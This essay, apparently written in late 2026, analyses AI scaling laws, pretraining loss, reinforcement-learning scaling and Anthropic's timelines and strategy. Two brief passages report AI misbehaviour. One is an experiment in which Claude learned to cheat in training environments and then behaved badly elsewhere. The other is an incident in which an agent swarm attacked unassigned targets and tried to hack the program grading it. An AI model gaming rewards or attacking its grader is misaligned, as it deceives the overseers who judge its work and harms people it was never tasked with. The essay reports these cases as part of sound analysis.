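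In a comment on the post, janus argued that smooth improvement can still produce a jump when one mistake ruins the whole task. This effect also helped make GPT-3's progress in arithmetic look sudden. If a task takes 100 tokens, raising the accuracy on each from 90 to 99 percent raises the chance of getting them all right from about one in 38,000 to 37 percent. nost had not considered this, but replied that ordinary writing is also a long chain of tokens and gets better gradually. The argument applies only to tasks that one mistake can ruin, such as writing a proof or a computer program, and these turned out to be the tasks people most wanted models to get better at.

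The prediction that little would come of abstract reasoning now looks wrong. OpenAI now publishes its models' loss on a fixed sample of its own code, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) traces this record back to GPT-3.5. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The loss fell by 23 percent from GPT-3.5 to that model, close to the corrected figure for the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues much like Gwern that the intelligence of modern AI comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that most other techniques only harness it.

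These results do not show that lower loss was enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to separate the two using reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, scores on an index of ability rose about half as fast as they did for the best open models overall. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' models. If it does, Gwern was right that small reductions in loss would matter a great deal, but about half of recent progress came from something his argument about text prediction does not cover.

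### The early believers

Gwern argues that in 2010 only a few "diehard connectionists", people who expected intelligence to come from large networks of simple units, could have predicted the following decade of deep learning. He names Moravec, Sutskever and Amodei, along with Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose laboratory developed the LSTM, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Legg forecast human-level AI for about 2028 while he was helping to found the company. Gwern was unsure whether Legg shared DeepMind's preference for building AI in modules.

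The list is unreliable as history. Moravec expected computing power to bring human-level machines, but he did not take neural networks seriously. Amodei has said that his views on scaling date from his work at Baidu, which began in 2014. Gwern also chose the names in hindsight, and judging these people's foresight would require knowing how many others held equally bold theories about AI that came to nothing.

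The list is more useful as evidence of who influenced whom. Gwern contrasted Google's laboratories with "Sutskever, Amodei and others" at OpenAI, who already believed in scaling. He took his main curves from papers Amodei had co-written, and adapted a chart from Amodei's "AI and Compute". *The Scaling Hypothesis* therefore recorded a view that Amodei already held, since his memo was then two or three years old. Gwern added an explanation of what a model must learn in order to remove the last of its loss, and a public argument that rivals could afford to do what OpenAI had done.

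## Anthropic: from scaling to a forecast and a company strategy

Gwern could extend a loss curve but did not know at what loss a model would match a person. Anthropic's founders had the same curve and did not know either. They used their own judgement to make a forecast from it, cautiously at first and later with dates, and based the company's strategy on that forecast.

### A thousandfold more compute

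Anthropic set out its reasoning in *Core views on AI safety* in March 2023. In a footnote, it estimated that GPT-3 had used about 250 times as much compute as GPT-2, and that the best models of 2023 used about 50 times as much as GPT-3. From trends in cost and spending, it expected the compute used in the largest training runs to grow another thousandfold in five years. Many people at the company felt that this growth could lead to human-level performance on most tasks. In the same footnote, Anthropic put the chance of "broadly human-level" AI within a decade at more than 10 percent.

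A thousandfold increase over five years is about fourfold a year, well below the tenfold annual growth the company reported for the past. The estimate also left out better algorithms, which Anthropic thought were improving faster than Moore's law. If the scaling laws held, the thousandfold increase would lower the loss by somewhat more than the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had. Anthropic acknowledged that whether this would lead to human-level performance was a matter of intuition, and most of the disagreement inside the company was about this.

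In 2019 the founders saw five possible "walls" to AI progress: handling images and sound as well as text, logical reasoning, speed of learning, transfer of skills between tasks, and long-term memory. By 2023 they thought the first two had been overcome, and most of the founders had become more confident that rapid progress would continue. The other three resemble the abilities that Sutskever, Sutton and Patel still find missing in AI. Anthropic added that the whole picture might be "completely wrongheaded", and that working on AI might have biased its judgement.

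### How "could" became "will"

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* replaces "human-level" with a more demanding standard, powerful AI. This is a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, better than the best people, and can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. Its owner can run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He says the system might have a different architecture from today's language models, so his forecast does not depend on the strong scaling hypothesis.

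In March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House science office its recommendations on AI policy. Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In its website announcement of the submission, however, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" and cited Amodei's essay, in which he wrote only that it could come as early as 2026. The submission also slightly lowered the essay's standard for powerful AI, from "smarter than" a Nobel Prize winner to "matching or exceeding" one, and left the millions of copies out of its list of properties.

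Amodei returned to the subject three times in the first half of 2026. In January, *The Adolescence of Technology* covered the dangers of powerful AI. He gave Patel his most detailed probabilities in February, and in June *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) argued for binding regulation. The table gives the wording in order.

| Date | What Anthropic or Amodei wrote or said |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | "greater than 10% likelihood" of broadly human-level AI within a decade |
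| October 2024 | Powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", or take much longer |
| March 2025, submission | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" |
| March 2025, announcement | "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" |
| January 2026 | "could be as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further |
| February 2026 | 90 percent within ten years; a "50/50" hunch of one to three years |
| June 2026 | "likely" if the scaling laws hold for "only a year or two longer" |

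Amodei told Patel that his confidence had risen from even odds in 2019 to 90 percent for the next ten years. He attributed about half of the remaining 10 percent to events such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories, and the other half to tasks whose results are hard to check. Later in the conversation he gave 95 or 99 percent for the same ten years, so the figure is approximate. His two estimates imply about a 50 percent chance by early 2029 and 90 percent by early 2036. The 40 percent chance for the years in between is easy to overlook when people quote only the earliest date.

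The June statement depends on a loose description of the scaling laws. Amodei wrote that they predict "an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities" as computing power grows, and linked to the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues. But the paper's formulas predict loss, not general abilities. Amodei may mean that abilities have improved steadily while compute has grown exponentially. That is a reasonable reading of the past decade, but no one has derived it as a law from the loss.

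### The argument for one to three years

Amodei's case for a date in the near future has four steps:

1. Models have risen from the level of a good school pupil to that of a doctoral student or a professional, and will keep improving.
2. Training on tasks that a computer can check, such as programming, also improves work that is harder to check.
3. Models that write code help their developers to build better models sooner.
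4. Businesses adopt the results faster than any earlier technology, but still not all at once.

Researchers have measured parts of the rise in ability. In a footnote to his January essay, Amodei cited a finding by the evaluator METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, with 50 percent reliability, tasks that take a person about four hours. He told Patel that scores on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, had risen from roughly 15 percent to 65–70 percent in a year and a quarter. The comparison with school and university is much less exact, because a model that can pass a doctoral student's exams can't necessarily do the student's research.

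In 2023 Amodei predicted that in about three years a model would be hard to tell from an educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel agreed in 2026 that this had come true, but he had assumed that such a model would also automate much of office work, and it had not. He still paid people to choose the best clips from his interview transcripts. He said models did the job at about seven out of ten, and he could not help them improve as he would an employee.

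The second step, from checkable tasks to others, rests mostly on judgement. A program can run another program's tests or verify a proof, and training can reward the result. It is harder to check automatically whether a novel is good or a plan for a Mars mission is sound. Amodei was almost certain that models would do all of a software engineer's work within one or two years. His remaining doubt was about tasks like writing novels and making scientific discoveries. He told Patel that skills were already carrying over to a substantial degree but gave no figures. Patel asked why he then separated the two kinds of task. Amodei answered that in the bad case many skills would carry over but some would not. His definition of powerful AI includes writing extremely good novels, so it would be delayed if that skill were among those that didn't carry over.

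### How much does AI speed up AI research?

In February, Amodei estimated that coding models sped up overall progress in AI research by a modest 15 to 20 percent, up from about 5 percent six months earlier. At 20 percent, a year's work would take ten months. Yet Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that AI was doing 90 percent of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its models.

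Both figures can be right because of Amdahl's law, which Amodei mentioned to Patel. Speeding up one part of a job can never save more time than that part takes. Suppose researchers spend 30 percent of their time writing code and AI makes this ten times faster. The whole job then takes 73 percent as long, so work goes 37 percent faster. Even if the code appeared instantly, work would go only 43 percent faster. For a much larger speedup, AI has to help with the other 70 percent, which includes choosing experiments and interpreting the results. In January Amodei thought models might build their successors without human help in as little as one to two years.

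Patel doubted even the present speed-up, citing a study in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI but were about 20 percent less productive. Amodei replied that Anthropic was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself, and that it saw the gains every few months when it released a new model. But new models also benefit from more compute and staff, so their release does not show how much AI contributed. The size of the speed-up matters more to the forecast than almost anything else. A 20 percent speed-up would shorten a three-year wait by only six months, while a model that could do the whole job might shorten it drastically.

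### Adoption and revenue

The best measurements are of adoption. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue grew from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025. He expected growth to slow somewhat in 2026. Large companies have to get approval from their lawyers and security staff, then explain a new tool to thousands of programmers. He thought that even after powerful AI exists, the industry might take one or two years, and conceivably five, to earn trillions of dollars.

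Patel suspected that AI developers use slow adoption as an excuse for what their models cannot do. He argued that an AI should be easier to bring in than a new employee, because it can read a company's files in minutes and needs no job interview, yet companies still hire people. Amodei agreed that the models were not yet powerful AI but insisted that the delays in adoption were real. Both explanations can be true. Fast-growing revenue shows that the models are useful, but useful tools may still be a long way from a country of geniuses.

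Amodei also expected physical limits to slow the effects of powerful AI. Cells take time to grow and clinical trials take time to run, however clever the researchers are. For this reason, although he expected powerful AI within a few years, he allowed another 5 to 10 for its main benefits in medicine.

### Kaplan and Clark

The 2023 statement was collective, so it doesn't show which founders were more or less confident. Jared Kaplan has since given his own forecast, telling the Guardian in December 2025 that AI would be able to do most white-collar work in two to three years. He also expected that, between 2027 and 2030, people would have to decide whether to let AI systems train their own successors. Amodei treats that process mostly as already happening and getting faster, whereas Kaplan described it as a step people could still refuse to take.

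Jack Clark, who long led the company's policy work, wrote on X in 2025 that powerful AI as Amodei defines it still seemed on track. He thought developers would be able to build it by the end of 2026 and run many copies in 2027, though he added that there were many reasons this might not happen. In an essay that October, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, he wrote that AI was already improving parts of its successors. He was optimistic about how far the technology would go and afraid of where that might lead.

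The three men's dates are close together, but this is weak corroboration because they work at the same company, see the same unreleased models and have discussed scaling with one another for years.

### Why a safety company trains large models

If capabilities grow predictably with compute, dangerous ones will probably arrive whether or not anyone has learned to control them. Anthropic concluded in 2023 that safety researchers had to work on the most capable models. Some problems, such as deliberate deception, might appear only near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles, with a model doing much of the judging. Researchers would also need large models to learn how a method changes with scale, and to produce convincing evidence if such models were dangerous. Paying for access to another company's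 model would not be enough, since some experiments require control over its weights and training.

This argument also assumes that scale alone does not give a model good values. Anthropic expected larger models to understand human values better, as they do other subjects, but nobody knew how to make a very powerful model act on those values reliably. The company compared the problem to chess, where a novice can't spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Human supervision could likewise become less effective as models became more capable.

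In 2026 Amodei gave a more specific account, in which pretraining on human writing gives a model many possible characters to imitate and later training mainly selects among them. In one experiment, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, and then began to behave badly in other ways, as if it had decided it was a bad person. The researchers solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could and explaining that this would help them find flaws in the environments. The two runs differed in how the model interpreted its cheating, which more compute would not have settled.

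Anthropic planned for three possibilities: existing safety methods might be nearly sufficient, making powerful AI safe might take a great deal of work, or it might be impossible. In the last case, the company would collect evidence and press the world to stop developing it. Anthropic warned that the worst case could look like the best one until very powerful systems existed, so the plan relies on researchers telling the two apart in time.

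### Does the forecast serve the company?

In the note *Anthropic*, Matuschak found the company's 2023 statement unpersuasive because it did not discuss incentives. Founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to go faster, and the company did not explain how it would resist those incentives. Quartz made a similar point about the January 2026 essay, calling it a warning "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". A forecast that AI will soon be enormously powerful helps a company raise money, even when it comes with a warning.

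Amodei was aware of the suspicion. In 2024 he wrote that he had said little about the benefits of AI partly because companies that praise their own technology sound like propagandists. He also believed in scaling before Anthropic existed. The commercial interest still matters for the parts of his case that outsiders can't check. In January, for example, he wrote that he could feel "the clock ticking down" as he watched the next few months' models take shape. Readers have reason to discount that claim more heavily than a published test result.

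Patel also objected that Anthropic was not buying computing power as if it believed its own forecast. A country of geniuses would be worth trillions of dollars a year, yet Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some of its rivals. Amodei answered that the company began 2026 with about $10 billion in annualised revenue and has to reserve data centres a year or two ahead. If revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and Anthropic could order that much compute. But if it placed that order and revenue grew only fivefold a year, to $250 billion, the company would owe four times what it earned.

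The power law gives another reason for restraint. In Amodei's example, a company with $100 billion of compute spends half on training. Raising the share to 70 percent would give it 1.4 times as much training compute, which by GPT-3's formula lowers the loss by less than 2 percent. The same $20 billion might be better spent on serving customers or hiring engineers. Patel replied that a company with millions of geniuses could have them do AI research or start businesses, so it wouldn't need to wait for customers.

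Amodei's answer is convincing for a company that may be wrong by a year or two and can't survive the mistake. It fits quite well with his even odds of one to three years, but badly with the company's press release, which said powerful AI "will emerge" by early 2027. On this point, the company's spending is probably a better guide to its beliefs than the press release.

### Racing and slowing down

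In 2023 Anthropic admitted that safety research on large models might speed up the arrival of dangerous ones. It had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it to the public until rivals had nearly caught up. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the accusation that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. The company later described Claude 3 Opus and its successors as advancing the frontier. The safety argument requires models close to the best available, but it does not clearly require Anthropic to build the best ones itself.

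In January 2026 Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe was so simple that if one company did not build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. He thought development could be slowed only slightly. Export controls could deny chips to those countries for a few years, and democracies could use part of the lead to build more carefully.

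By September, Amodei (2026) had gone further, calling in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, gives Amodei's two reasons. The first is that AI systems were now helping to build their successors across the industry, including at Anthropic. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had assigned to them and tried to hack the program grading them. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, reported Amodei's warning that such swarms could take over the internet in as little as six months.

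Amodei thought "an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). In February he had told Patel that progress had gone roughly as he expected. In September he called the exponential growth a "warning sign", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*.

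The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, had found the January essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements, but Ball described the September essay as a real reversal. Amodei had certainly changed his mind about what was possible, though in January he had left room for much stronger action if the evidence of danger grew. He still rejected the 2023 open letter that called for a pause. He wrote that models were then so weak that studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. That analogy supports his timing, but it also implies that early safety research, which Anthropic had given as a reason for building models, was less valuable.

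In November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the charge was that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed to the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. In 2023 Anthropic had planned to promise publicly that it would develop more capable models only if they met safety standards. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster progress, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 of them by 24 November.

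Amodei's own words support part of the charge. He told Patel that one of Anthropic's biggest priorities was removing the remaining obstacles to closing the loop in which models help to build better models. His best defence is that one company's withdrawal would change little and would leave the field to less careful developers. A company that asks everyone to slow down can refuse to stop alone without contradicting itself, much as a government can support disarmament without disarming first.

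But that defence conflicts with another part of his forecast. He told Patel that coding models were beginning to give the leading developer an advantage that would grow over time. If so, the leader's actions greatly affect everyone's pace. The defence is weaker now that Anthropic is one of the leaders than it was when Anthropic was a small company following others.

### The forecast in December 2026

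No released model met Amodei's definition of powerful AI by early December 2026, but models had come much closer in the two years since he wrote it. One of his examples was proving unsolved theorems. In January he wrote that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved math problems, and in November an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, long one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

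Progress on paid work was also fast. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2's score was about sixteen times the best score from 13 months earlier, but it still fell short on most projects, whereas powerful AI should do such work better than the best people.

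The research group Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees on any task, although Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. The models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. This resembles the division Amodei described in February between rapid progress where a computer can check the answer and less certain progress where success depends on judgement.

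Revenue was growing about as fast as Amodei's argument requires. The writer Benjamin Todd calculated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July. Data centre capacity was further behind. In its 2025 submission, Anthropic projected that training a single leading model would take about five gigawatts of power by 2027. Epoch AI estimated that the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026 had 0.95 gigawatts, so such a training run would need more than five sites of that size linked together.

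Some versions of the forecast have therefore held up better than others. The claim that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" was too loose to be proved wrong. The 2025 announcement that it "will emerge" in late 2026 or early 2027 had only a few months left and was probably too early. Amodei gave even odds of one to three years, a period that runs until early 2029, and the results so far make those odds look more reasonable than they did when he gave them. The 2023 estimate set only a minimum, a more than 10 percent chance within a decade, and the results since then suggest the chance is well above that.

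## What the results of 2025 and 2026 say about compute and ideas

In his forecast, Amodei assumes that known methods will keep improving with more compute. Sutskever and Sutton expect those methods to fall short without a new idea. For several years outsiders could hardly check either view, because AI companies rarely published their models' loss. OpenAI did so in November 2026, and Anthropic followed in December.

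### OpenAI's loss record

Pachocki released figures on how well OpenAI's base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained with reinforcement learning, predicted the same sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models. The prediction loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

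Scaling laws would suggest a gradual slowdown instead, because each doubling of compute reduces loss by less than the one before. The middle column below assumes that compute grew fourfold a year, the lower end of Epoch AI's estimate for leading models, and that the exponent in GPT-3's formula also holds for code.

| Year | Loss expected from compute | Loss OpenAI measured |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.99 | 0.99 (GPT-3.5) |
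| 2023 | 0.93 | 0.91 (GPT-4) |
| 2024 | 0.87 | Close to GPT-4 |
| 2025 | 0.81 | Close to GPT-4 |
| 2026 | 0.76 | 0.76 (the model that produced new mathematics) |

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. The main exception in between was GPT-4.5, a larger model. So the loss ended up about where steady growth in compute would have put it, but most of the drop came in the last year.

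That is what one would expect of a company that fell behind and then caught up. gw (2026) gives such an account of OpenAI in *gw's Shortform*. In this account, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. Around March 2026 it finished a model that Greg Brockman, one of its founders, described as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. With those problems solved, the company could quickly use computing power it already had. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks any more exciting explanation should have to be more convincing than this one.

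The close match in the table is partly luck. GPT-3's exponent comes from web text, and code may have a different one. Better methods should also have lowered the loss. If effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, as the 2026 review of Cotra's report estimated, the same formula would give a loss of about 0.63 by now.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wishes that OpenAI had plotted loss against training compute instead of release dates. That plot would help show whether the gains came from better methods, which would put a model below the old curve at the same compute, or from more compute, which would move it further along the same curve. Chip sales offer only a hint about which it was. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. This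 growth was therefore not speeding up when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster, though the company could still have given more of its chips to one training run.

Part of the curve's shape may also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries about this and that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small, though Mowshowitz doubts that it explains the result. He also mentions that the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer splits the same file into 950 tokens instead of 1,000, a total loss of 910 nats becomes 0.96 per token instead of 0.91, although the model predicts the file just as well. Such a change could have hidden some progress in 2024, but it would not explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again. Newer models may also have trained on more code, which would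 help them on this sample more than on other text. Raschka expects some future gains in pretraining to come from such decisions about training data.

### What the drop means for each version

The record supports Gwern's view, since a small fall in loss came with the ability to do mathematics that GPT-4 could not. But no version of the hypothesis predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had made such a prediction.

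Sutskever gave his interview in November 2025, just before the flat stretch ended. His description of pretraining fitted OpenAI's models of the previous two years quite well. He also doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. By GPT-3's formula, lowering the loss from GPT-4's level to 0.76 would take about 40 times as much compute, and the results in mathematics make his doubt harder to share. He could reply that reinforcement learning had improved enormously since then, and that two years of accumulated research is an example of the ideas he wanted. But that research would be a modest example, because he was predicting a new way of learning and gw describes ordinary improvements to pretraining.

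Sutton can accept all of these results, because he sees a lower loss on code as a better imitation of programmers, and he never denied that imitation improves with scale.

The cause of the drop matters most for predicting dates. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would reach that range in about half a year at the faster rate, or about three years at the old rate. If gw is right, the fast rate came from a backlog that OpenAI can use up only once. Kaplan has also published Anthropic's loss curve, which falls over time too, but the two curves aren't directly comparable because each company uses its own text and tokenizer.

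### Better models with the same loss

Models have become more capable even when their pretraining loss has barely changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. For almost three years, OpenAI made its models much better while its pretraining hardly advanced. That period fits Amodei's version of the scaling hypothesis, which requires only an objective the model can keep learning from, but not a version that relies on text prediction alone.

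OpenAI's loss broke its trend in 2026, but two broad measures of ability did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, the text in which they work through a problem. Loss on a fixed file does not measure that skill. Whatever the explanation, the mismatch is a reason not to treat a sevenfold change in the loss as a sevenfold change in progress.

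It is also hard to say how much reinforcement learning (RL) contributed by itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* finds that progress sped up at about the time when developers used more RL, spent more compute on running the models and had them write out their reasoning, all within a few months. Progress sped up on three of Epoch AI's four measures. The fourth, based on a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, rose in a straight line. WeirdML allows models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent RL has not focused on such conditions, which may be why progress there did not speed up. If so, the gains were largest where developers had trained for them, which is close to Sutskever's complaint about generalisation.

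### A rising line or a ceiling?

The steady gains from RL that Amodei described to Patel would form a straight line against the logarithm of training. The largest published study found a different shape. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours training models mainly on mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. They describe the score *R* after an amount of compute *C* as

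*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)^*B*).

Here *R*₀ is the starting score and *A* is the ceiling. *C*ₘ is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. The score rises slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off as it approaches *A*.

The two shapes are easy to confuse. In this invented example, the first curve starts at 20 percent and can't rise above 60 percent, with *C*ₘ = 100 and *B* = 0.5, while the second gains 10.4 points with every tenfold increase.

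| RL compute (relative) | Curve that levels off (%) | Curve that keeps rising (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.6 | 29.6 |
| 100 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 1,000 | 50.4 | 50.4 |
| 10,000 | 56.4 | 60.8 |
| 100,000 | 58.8 | 71.2 |

A developer who had measured only the first three rows could not tell which curve the model was on, though the next hundredfold increase in compute would add about 21 points on one and 8 on the other. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that both shapes can approximate the same training process over a limited range. In the paper's experiments, how well an early fit predicted later scores depended on the training problems and the test. The reports Amodei cited may therefore be accurate and still not be enough to predict scores at higher compute.

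Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted their curve to the first half of the run and used it to forecast the second half closely. Their best method had a ceiling of 61 percent on problems kept out of training.

But in one test the ceiling rose from 52 to 61 percent when the team used more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. The programs that wrote the answers and the programs that updated the weights had been computing slightly different probabilities, which had harmed the training. This fits Amodei's 2017 list well, since two of its factors concern numerical problems. Many other popular techniques changed only how fast a model approached its ceiling. The team's final recipe, ScaleRL, combined methods that other researchers had already published.

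A larger model helped even more. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, reports that the larger model matched the 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth of the RL compute and then passed it. So each run can level off while the best available model keeps improving, provided that developers keep changing the model, the problems or the method. This weakens the simplest reading of Sutskever's remark that current methods would "peter out". But a steady rise across several generations of models is not evidence that more compute with an unchanged recipe would have been enough. The experiments used small models and tasks with clear answers, and the leading companies have not published comparable curves for their own models.

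### The price of a right answer

Even if performance keeps improving with compute, further gains may become too expensive, since each equal gain takes ten times as much compute as the last. Ord made this criticism in 2025 after comparing OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model. By his reading, it took about 10,000 times as much RL compute to match the improvement from using 100 times as much compute while answering. He concluded that much of the benefit of RL came from teaching models to use long chains of reasoning, which take extra compute every time somebody asks a question.

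Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, explains why RL takes so much compute. A grade of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, however long the answer is. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the grade carries about 0.08 bits on average. In pretraining, every token in the text provides a correction.

He recommends having a stronger model grade every token that a weaker model writes. This resembles the value functions Sutskever discussed, because the weaker model gets feedback close to where it made a mistake. But it requires a stronger model, so it is more obviously useful for improving small models than for improving the best one.

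Learning from a single bit can also be an advantage, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said in a conversation with Patel that 张 covered in the Chinese news article *我们距离RSI还有多远？*. A model that imitates examples has to match every token, including ones that do not matter, whereas in RL it learns only whether its answer worked. Millidge also thinks people overlook the stage before RL, in which developers train a model on large amounts of synthetic reasoning. He says this stage brings the model about 80 percent of the way to its final level.

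RL also started from a small base. Khatri and colleagues mention that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75 percent as much compute for RL as for pretraining. A developer starting there could increase RL compute 27-fold before it matched pretraining compute, and OpenAI increased it more than tenfold between o1 and o3 alone. Once the two are equal, RL compute can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. The forum post *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, written before the 2026 models, argued that the speed-up might therefore be a one-time gain from catching up, which moved the long-term trend forward by less than a year. The argument is sound about compute, but it leaves out improvements in method like those Khatri and colleagues found.

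### Does RL teach anything new?

Amodei expects RL to generalise, as pretraining did, once its tasks are broad enough. Cheng and colleagues tested the narrow case by training two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other kinds of task one model's score rose while the other's fell. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training helped with programming but not with every other kind of task.

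The team also found that after RL, the models usually did better when given one attempt at a problem, but in mathematics they often solved fewer problems than before when given 1,024 attempts. The training made certain approaches more likely and nearly eliminated others that some problems needed. Qwen used an average of 3.24 different approaches to a question before RL and 2.66 afterwards.

Not all the results suggest that RL only selects from what pretraining has already put there. On a planning task, RL raised Qwen's success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024 attempts. After RL, 12.7 percent of its answers used an approach that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original model. The original model might have produced some of those approaches with more attempts, so the experiment can't settle whether they were new.

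Amodei could say that mathematics problems alone are the kind of narrow training data he warned about. That is fair, and these models are small. But the results give him no reason to assume that skills will carry over, and they show that the starting model matters a great deal. Sutton would probably see this dependence on the starting model as a sign that human text limits what the system learns later.

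The conversation that 张 covers supports Sutton more directly on learning after release. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, said that a model loses some of its earlier general abilities after several hundred small updates based on imitation. RL changes the weights much less, so the model keeps more of what it knew but takes in little new knowledge. Millidge added that a base model eventually stops improving with continued training, which is why companies start again with new ones. Developers are working around the problem. The makers of Cursor, a programming tool, test an updated version of their model every five hours and release it if it has improved, so the model learns from experience in a sense, but under the company's control.

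### Ideas that need scale

According to the growth figures in the review of Cotra's report, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, with better methods contributing a factor of 3 and additional hardware a factor of about 3.6. On a logarithmic scale, methods account for roughly 46 percent of the growth. Ivanov's estimate is similar, at about half, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. But he was separating pretraining from everything else, which included some extra compute for RL, so the two estimates do not confirm each other.

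Such a division assumes that a method saves the same factor of compute at every scale, which is often false. Suppose an old design has a loss of 4 × *C*^(−0.08) and a new one has 4 × *C*^(−0.10), where *C* is compute. The two are equally good at *C* = 1. At larger *C*, the old design needs *C*^1.25 units of compute to match the new one, so the new design saves a factor of *C*^0.25, which grows with *C*.

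| Compute used by the new design | Compute the old design needs | Saving from the new design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 times |
| 100,000,000 | 10 billion | 100 times |

If a company moves from the second row to the third, its measured algorithmic progress is tenfold, even though nobody invented anything in the meantime. Somebody had already invented the new design, but it was of little use until there was enough compute. The transformer's advantage over older networks is of this kind if Amodei is right that the two improve along different slopes as compute grows. Khatri and colleagues found the reverse in RL, where methods that looked best in small runs fell behind in large ones, and they took this as an instance of the bitter lesson.

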